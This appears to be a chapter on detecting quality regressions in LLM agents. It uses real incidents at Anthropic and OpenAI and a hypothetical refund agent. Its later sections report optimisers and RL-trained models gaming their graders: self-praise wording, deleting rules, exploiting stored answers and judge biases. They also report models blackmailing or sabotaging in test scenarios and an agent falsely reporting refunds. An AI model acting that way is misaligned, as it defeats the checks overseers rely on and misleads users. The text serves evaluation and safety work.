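On 5 August, Anthropic began misrouting about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse responses. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

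In late August, a configuration mistake made some models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or write code with obvious syntax errors. Around the same time, new code exposed a fault that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Engineers had removed an earlier workaround that was hiding this fault because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

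Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, engineers' spot checks and a release to a small "canary" group. It writes that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming agent might write a syntax error, read the error message and correct it. A check of the final code would pass, although the user waited longer.

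Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Misrouting that affected 0.8% of requests could lower a pass rate by at most 0.8 points. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran the same model and prompt ten times on 150 maths problems, and accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%.

The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's server change. It eventually corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

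### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Evidence before release | What users saw | End of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: lower default reasoning effort | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | A less intelligent agent | 7 April |
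| 26 March: removal of old reasoning after an idle hour | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
| 16 April: length limit in the system prompt | No regression in several weeks of testing | Worse code | 20 April |

Anthropic's evaluations had shown a small loss from the lower reasoning effort, and the company judged that shorter waits were worth it. Users disagreed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts all three changes as problems that the evaluations failed to catch, but in this case the company misjudged how much a loss it had already measured would matter.

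The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper by removing earlier reasoning once. A bug made the program remove it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. One experiment ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build.

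The length limit, which resembles the shop's own word limit, capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the length limit in place, and Anthropic withdrew it.

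The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Some users investigated the decline themselves. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms it describes largely match.

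Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public build and to run a broad evaluation suite on each model for every system prompt change. It will also gradually release changes that might make the agent less capable.

### Finding out why the suite missed it

When a bad reply reaches a customer despite the suite, the shop can use the transcript to find out why:

1. Run the existing graders on the transcript. If they pass it, the shop either has no criterion for the fault or has a check that doesn't apply the criterion well.
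2. If they fail it, look for a task that covers the situation. If there isn't one, the suite never gave the agent a chance to make the mistake.
3. If there is a task, run it many times on the tested build. If the agent fails occasionally, the effect was too small to show up in the usual number of trials.
4. If it never fails, compare the tested build with the released one, including the prompt, settings and servers.

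The table applies these explanations to the incidents and to the refund agent.

| Cause of the miss | Incident | Possible equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion for the quality | GPT-4o's sycophancy | The agent agrees with customers who misstate the policy |
| Situation absent from the suite | Claude Code's lost reasoning | A customer answers the agent's question the next day |
| Effect too small to see | Misrouting of 0.8% of Claude requests | The agent gives a wrong time limit in one reply in 125 |
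| Tested build different from the released one | Claude Code's internal builds | The suite uses a newer payment tool than customers do |

An incident can have more than one cause. The reasoning was lost only after an idle hour, and differences between builds also made the loss hard to reproduce. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the original evaluations lacked the right tasks or had too few to reveal the 3% drop from the length limit. Missing tasks seem more likely, since the drop appeared in one evaluation from a broader set. The shop's 200-task suite could easily miss a drop of that size even with the right kinds of task.

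### Removing one change at a time

Anthropic removes prompt lines in a method called ablation. The team runs the same suite on the new version and on copies that each lack one of the changes. If removing a change restores the score, that change contributed to the drop.

Changes that are harmless on their own can also do harm together. Suppose the shop adds two lines to the refund agent's prompt. One limits replies to 60 words, and the other requires them to begin with thanks and an apology. The shop runs its 40 tasks about deductions on four versions of the agent.

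| Lines added to the prompt | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 36 |
| Word limit only | 36 |
| Thanks and apology only | 35 |
| Both | 26 |

The two lines cause the loss together, since removing either one from the new prompt restores most of the score. The apology uses up the words that the agent needs to explain the deduction. Adding each line separately to the old prompt would miss this, because each would seem harmless on its own. If either of two lines is enough to cause a failure, removing only one won't fix it, so the shop also has to test the prompt with both removed.

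The GPT-4o update may have involved this kind of combination. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, and the results looked good. Ablation wouldn't have helped without a measure of sycophancy, because it can only locate a regression that at least one grader can detect.

Testing many lines also produces false alarms, as testing many slices does. Anthropic gives no error bars for its 3% drop, which appeared in only one of the evaluations. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared with two models, and removing the line had little downside. The shop should repeat the comparison with new trials before removing a line that prevents false refund claims.

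The same approach works for the software and hardware around the model. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off, to reduce the possible causes. The team then ran evaluations on different program versions, prompts and types of hardware. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team stopped using it. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-reply, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

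The team found no single large cause. Part of the decline may have come from how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. Evaluations showed that performance falls as the number of summaries in a session grows, and a growing share of sessions were using them. Comparing two versions on the same short tasks wouldn't have revealed this, because performance could decline in long sessions even if both versions were equally good.

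### Replaying a recorded run

Ablation requires new trials, and the agent may not repeat a rare failure in any of them. Replay avoids this problem by reusing the recorded results of a failed run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that records the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next.

In a full replay, every such step returns its recorded output, so the run repeats without new model calls. This tests the ordinary code that connects the steps. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some steps to run with new code, while the rest return their recorded outputs. The developer can then test a proposed fix against a recorded failure.

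One of Chronicle's examples is an agent that uses the order number as the refund amount. In the shop, this would mean requesting $4,417 for order 4417. The developers add a maximum refund to the payment tool. The replay then runs the new tool on the model's recorded request for $4,417, and the test passes if the tool blocks the payment. This shows that the limit stops this request, but a $100 limit would still allow a refund of $83 when the correct amount is $38.

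The test must run the tool, because a replay that also returned the tool's recorded output would report the $4,417 refund whether or not the developers had fixed the tool. Chawla and Koul compared both methods on six incidents, including this refund, an email sent to too many people and the deletion of a live file. Cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the fixed code in all six, while tests that replayed every output failed both versions.

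Chawla and Koul then made 192 copies of the fixed tools, each with one small deliberate change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests gave 51 copies a different verdict from the fixed tool. Another 110 behaved the same way on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected the change. The other 31 changed only details that the tests ignored. None of the copies that passed allowed the recorded unsafe action, but the 110 undetectable changes show how little one recording covers. The shop should add requests with amounts just below and above its limit.

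This is early evidence for the method. The benchmark has only six short incidents, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together. They also replaced the model with simulated calls that always return the same output. Twenty full replays of each run were identical, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when a real model runs during part of a replay.

Replay works best for testing changes in the code around the model. It might have helped catch Claude Code's lost reasoning if Anthropic had recorded a session with an idle hour and checked what the program sent to the model afterwards. But like AgentAssay's stored transcripts, a recording can't show the effect of a new prompt or model, so measuring the effect of the length limit would still have required new trials.

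Recordings also go out of date. If new code calls a replayed step more or fewer times than the original run did, Chronicle stops with an error, and the developer has to make a new recording. Chronicle doesn't detect when different steps run in a new order if each is still called the same number of times. Any tool that runs during a replay needs a test database, just as in the suite.

### Staged rollout and production monitoring

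In a staged rollout, a small share of users get the new version first, and the share grows if no problem appears. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a day and a new version spoils 10% of its replies. If 5% of requests go to that version, about 5 customers a day get a spoiled reply, compared with 100 in a full release.

Releasing a new version to a small group first limits the harm a fault can do, but it also provides less evidence of faults. Anthropic's canary groups didn't reveal its server faults in 2025. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 375 requests, but a person or an automated check still has to recognise it. Code can easily detect Thai characters in an English reply, but a slightly less helpful reply is much harder to notice. The shop also can't compare the two versions on the same tasks, because they serve different customers.

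The early group also has to include situations where the new version could fail. If the shop tries it only on simple requests during office hours, it won't find out what happens when a customer returns to a conversation the next day. Anthropic's plans include soak periods, in which a version runs for a while before the rollout continues. A longer trial would give slow problems time to appear, but it wouldn't have solved the GPT-4o problem if OpenAI had still measured mainly whether users liked the responses.

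Production monitoring means checking the agent's behaviour while it serves real users. The shop can grade a random sample of replies and record the model, prompt, program version and server behind each one. It should also put complaints and software changes on the same timeline. Codex's improved feedback command let the team trace a reported conversation to the hardware that processed it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

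Splitting results into groups can locate a problem that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later compared the personality settings that users could choose and found that the "Nerdy" setting accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

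That led OpenAI to examine the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the habit returned in that model. Few teams would think to write a check for this habit in advance, so someone still has to read ordinary replies.

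Monitoring can't depend entirely on complaints. A Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ said that people notice bad output in conversation, but in automated work it can go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". The shop can supplement complaints by regularly sending test requests through the same servers its customers use, with the payment tool connected to a test database. This would also detect server faults that don't occur in a separate test environment.

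The shop should keep the previous version ready and decide in advance when to restore it. The severe failures that block a release should also stop a rollout, while after a small rise in complaints, an employee might first read more transcripts. Restoring the old version doesn't correct replies that customers have already received, so the shop also needs the version number on each transcript to find the customers it has to contact.

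## What happens when an agent is tuned to pass its checks

After a bad release, the shop will probably write several new prompts, run each one on its suite and keep the one with the highest score. A program can automate this, using a language model to write the prompts. In both cases, a version can score highest by handling refunds better or by benefiting from the grader's mistakes, and the score alone doesn't show which.

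### Two refund prompts

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the credit a judge gives for features that don't make the output better, and noise is random error. Picking the highest score favours versions that are better, but also versions whose scores are raised by bias or noise.

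Suppose the refund agent's current prompt produces 20 bad replies in 100, and the judge has a coverage of 0.8 and a false failure rate of 0.1. The shop tries two new prompts. Prompt A makes the agent reread the policy before answering, which halves the number of bad replies. Prompt B makes the agent end every reply with "I have checked this carefully against our refund policy." The replies are no better, but the added sentence makes the judge more likely to pass them, so its coverage falls to 0.4 and its false failure rate to 0.05.

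| Prompt | Good replies in 100 | Good replies that pass | Bad replies that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 72 | 4 | 76% |
| A | 90 | 81 | 2 | 83% |
| B | 80 | 76 | 12 | 88% |

The shop would choose B, and the number of bad replies that pass would triple. The shop had measured its judge correctly, but only on replies from the old prompt.

A prompt can also win by chance. If the shop tried 20 prompts that were all exactly as good as the current one, each on 100 new replies, the best would score about 84% on average. A holdout exposes this because luck doesn't carry over to new requests. Prompt B's advantage does carry over, so B would also score about 88% on a holdout graded by the same judge. Someone has to label some of B's replies to discover that its score is misleading.

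Even with a perfect grader, tuning can go wrong if no task covers cases where the agent should avoid a behaviour. As Anthropic warns, "One-sided evals create one-sided optimization".

### An optimiser that followed its grader's mistakes

Wahi ran automatic tuning for several months on systems that review contracts and assess software. A language model, the optimiser, rewrote a prompt, and the tuning system tested the new version and kept it if the score did not drop.

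In one early prototype, an optimiser tuned the prompt of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the harness filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the ruined prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake. The original judge was therefore slightly less accurate than a program that always answers 3. A team can easily check for this before it starts tuning.

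In another case, the labels were wrong. A program that imported reviewers' decisions marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke a rule. The agent correctly flagged one agreement for lacking mandatory tax clauses, but because of the wrong label, its answer was counted as a false alarm. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

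In the third case, which involved no bug or wrong label, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faults in contracts.

Wahi also found that runs with access to stored answers scored 100% on a suite where clean runs scored 68.1%.

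Like Wahi's earlier cases, these show what can go wrong but not how often it does. All the systems used models from one family, and each figure comes from a single run.

### Safeguards and what they miss

Wahi's later system separates proposing a change from approving and applying it. One model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third approves or rejects the draft. None of the three models can use tools. A coordinating agent applies approved edits, reruns the suite and reverses any edit that lowers the pass rate.

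Before the judge sees a draft, code rejects it if it changes too much, adds too many examples, includes instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. Over about 50 rounds of tuning, Wahi counts 13 edits that the safeguards stopped or reversed. A judge that only reads an edit can't reliably predict its effect. This judge had approved six of the 13 before the suite showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

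The figure of 13 overstates what the automatic safeguards achieved, because it includes the placeholder prompt, which a person caught. It also includes two others that added too many examples because the optimiser's instructions allowed three while the code allowed one.

Rerunning the suite can't catch an edit that raises the score for the wrong reason. Judging from Wahi's descriptions, each safeguard would have caught only some of the failures.

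| Failure | Code check | Holdout with the same grader | Planted case | Person reading the edit and transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined judge prompt | Yes, if it tests the output format | No | No | Yes |
| Deleted tax rules | No | Only if its labels are right | No | Yes, if they know the rules |
| Favoured wording | No | No | No | Probably |
| Access to stored answers | No | Only if its answers are out of reach | Yes | Probably |

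**Holdouts.** Wahi's largest suite had 100 cases, with 81 for tuning and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement carried over, but even if no held-out case got worse, a rough 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 24. The two gains look so similar partly because 10.5 is the closest to 11.1 that a group of 19 can get. Wahi's other holdouts had only four to eight cases, enough to reveal a collapse but little else.

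The system also measures the held-out pass rate after every round to detect overfitting. If a team uses that rate to choose a version, it is no longer an independent measure of how well that version performs.

**Planted cases.** One of Wahi's suites accidentally included a case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent would report it, so a perfect score was a sign of cheating. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. The shop could write a task that requires a reference number that isn't in the material the agent receives. It should leave this task out of the score and hide it from the optimiser, which might otherwise add a rule to pass it. A planted case can reveal that answers have leaked to the agent, but not that the agent has learned to use wording the checks favour. It would also miss an agent that failed the case deliberately.

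A person can review each new line in a prompt by asking whether it would still be right if the shop replaced every task in its suite. "Customers have 30 days to request a refund" would still be right because it comes from the policy, but "Hand over any request about a kettle" would not. Wahi leaves this question to the judge that approves edits, which is risky because the optimiser can learn what that judge accepts. The optimiser gets up to three attempts at each edit and keeps a record of the judge's objections to earlier attempts.

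In the one run for which Wahi reports full token usage, diagnosing, drafting and approving took about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite took about 45 million. When almost all the tokens go to measurement, it makes sense to have a person confirm that the measurements are right.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers can also use a rubric to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a request, a grader gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over hundreds of steps, so responses that exploit a grader's weaknesses have many more chances to appear and be rewarded than when developers choose between a few prompts.

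*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards based on a rubric for each question with rewards based on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to a relative 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against doctors' criteria. But GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. That effect can't easily explain the smaller gain, up to 7%, on multiple-choice science questions with known answers.

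In the study closest to the refund agent, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks in a simulated support department for a computer-parts shop. Some of these tasks involve deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund. On 150 held-out tasks, the share in which the model met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model's score also rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail tasks in τ²-bench, which has its own graders and wasn't part of the training.

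In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 900 tasks with long lists of requirements. The model met 73.4% of criteria on held-out tasks, up from 57.9% before training, and gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks. Before training, the rubric writers tested the judge on each criterion by editing a response so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too. The shop could do this by taking a good reply and deleting the reason it gives for a deduction. Both studies come from Surge AI, which sells training data, and the second reports only one training run.

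In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), experts compared research plans from a model before and after training and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. But they usually found those plans less feasible, choosing them on that measure in only 36.4% of comparisons. Scores from the grader, a copy of the untrained model, rose throughout training, but scores from a stronger judge stopped showing improvement after about step 120, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

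### When the reward rises and quality falls

Wang and colleagues studied this divergence by planting known biases in a judge. In one setting, the judge gave extra reward to responses containing self-praise, much as the shop's judge favoured Prompt B. The model being trained learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings, while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a separate test of following instructions, the model scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training with the ordinary judge, and 23.7% after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

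The model found some biases by step 68 and others only around step 478. It tended to find a bias sooner when the feature it favoured was already more common in good responses than in bad ones. A short trial may therefore miss weaknesses that the model would exploit with longer training.

This can happen without a planted bias. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses. GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Greater strictness could explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o mini's rose.

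The researchers then removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. For the largest model, this raised the average score Claude gave it late in training by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The scores still declined, but less than before. In science, they fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

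A better training judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's newly passed criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

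Many of the wrongly credited responses met only part of a criterion. A judge might make the same mistake with the shop's criterion "If there is a deduction, the reply gives the amount and the reason" by passing a reply that gives only the amount. The shop could split the criterion in two before tuning the agent.

Even the more accurate judge didn't prevent a decline in overall quality. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the three stronger judges the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's medical answers for 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is a plausible cause, though the study didn't test it by changing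 the rubrics.

The shop's rubric is better balanced, with 8 of its 20 points for statements that match the policy and the database. But it doesn't penalize padding, so only the separate word limit would stop a tuned agent from writing longer and longer replies.

Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model to follow instructions, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the average length fell by a third. Goel and colleagues prevented longer plans by penalizing any over 750 words. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes another approach, improving the rubric before training. The choice of rubric matters. In *Rubricon* (2026), the same model trained the same way scored higher on doctors' criteria with one set of generated rubrics than with another.

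### Training on cases like the test

A model can also improve on a test without improving much elsewhere, even if the grader is always right. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of runs. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate to 15%. When the example responses also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

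But training on situations like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

Training worked better with a very different set of examples, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice. It matched the best improvement on the original test with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model did better in the audits.

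If the shop tunes its agent on 20 variations of the kettle task, the agent may stop reporting refunds it never made when the payment service fails, but still claim to have arranged an exchange when it hasn't. A held-out test set made of more kettle tasks wouldn't reveal this. The shop should keep some kinds of failure out of tuning entirely, for example by tuning on failed payments and testing on failed exchanges.
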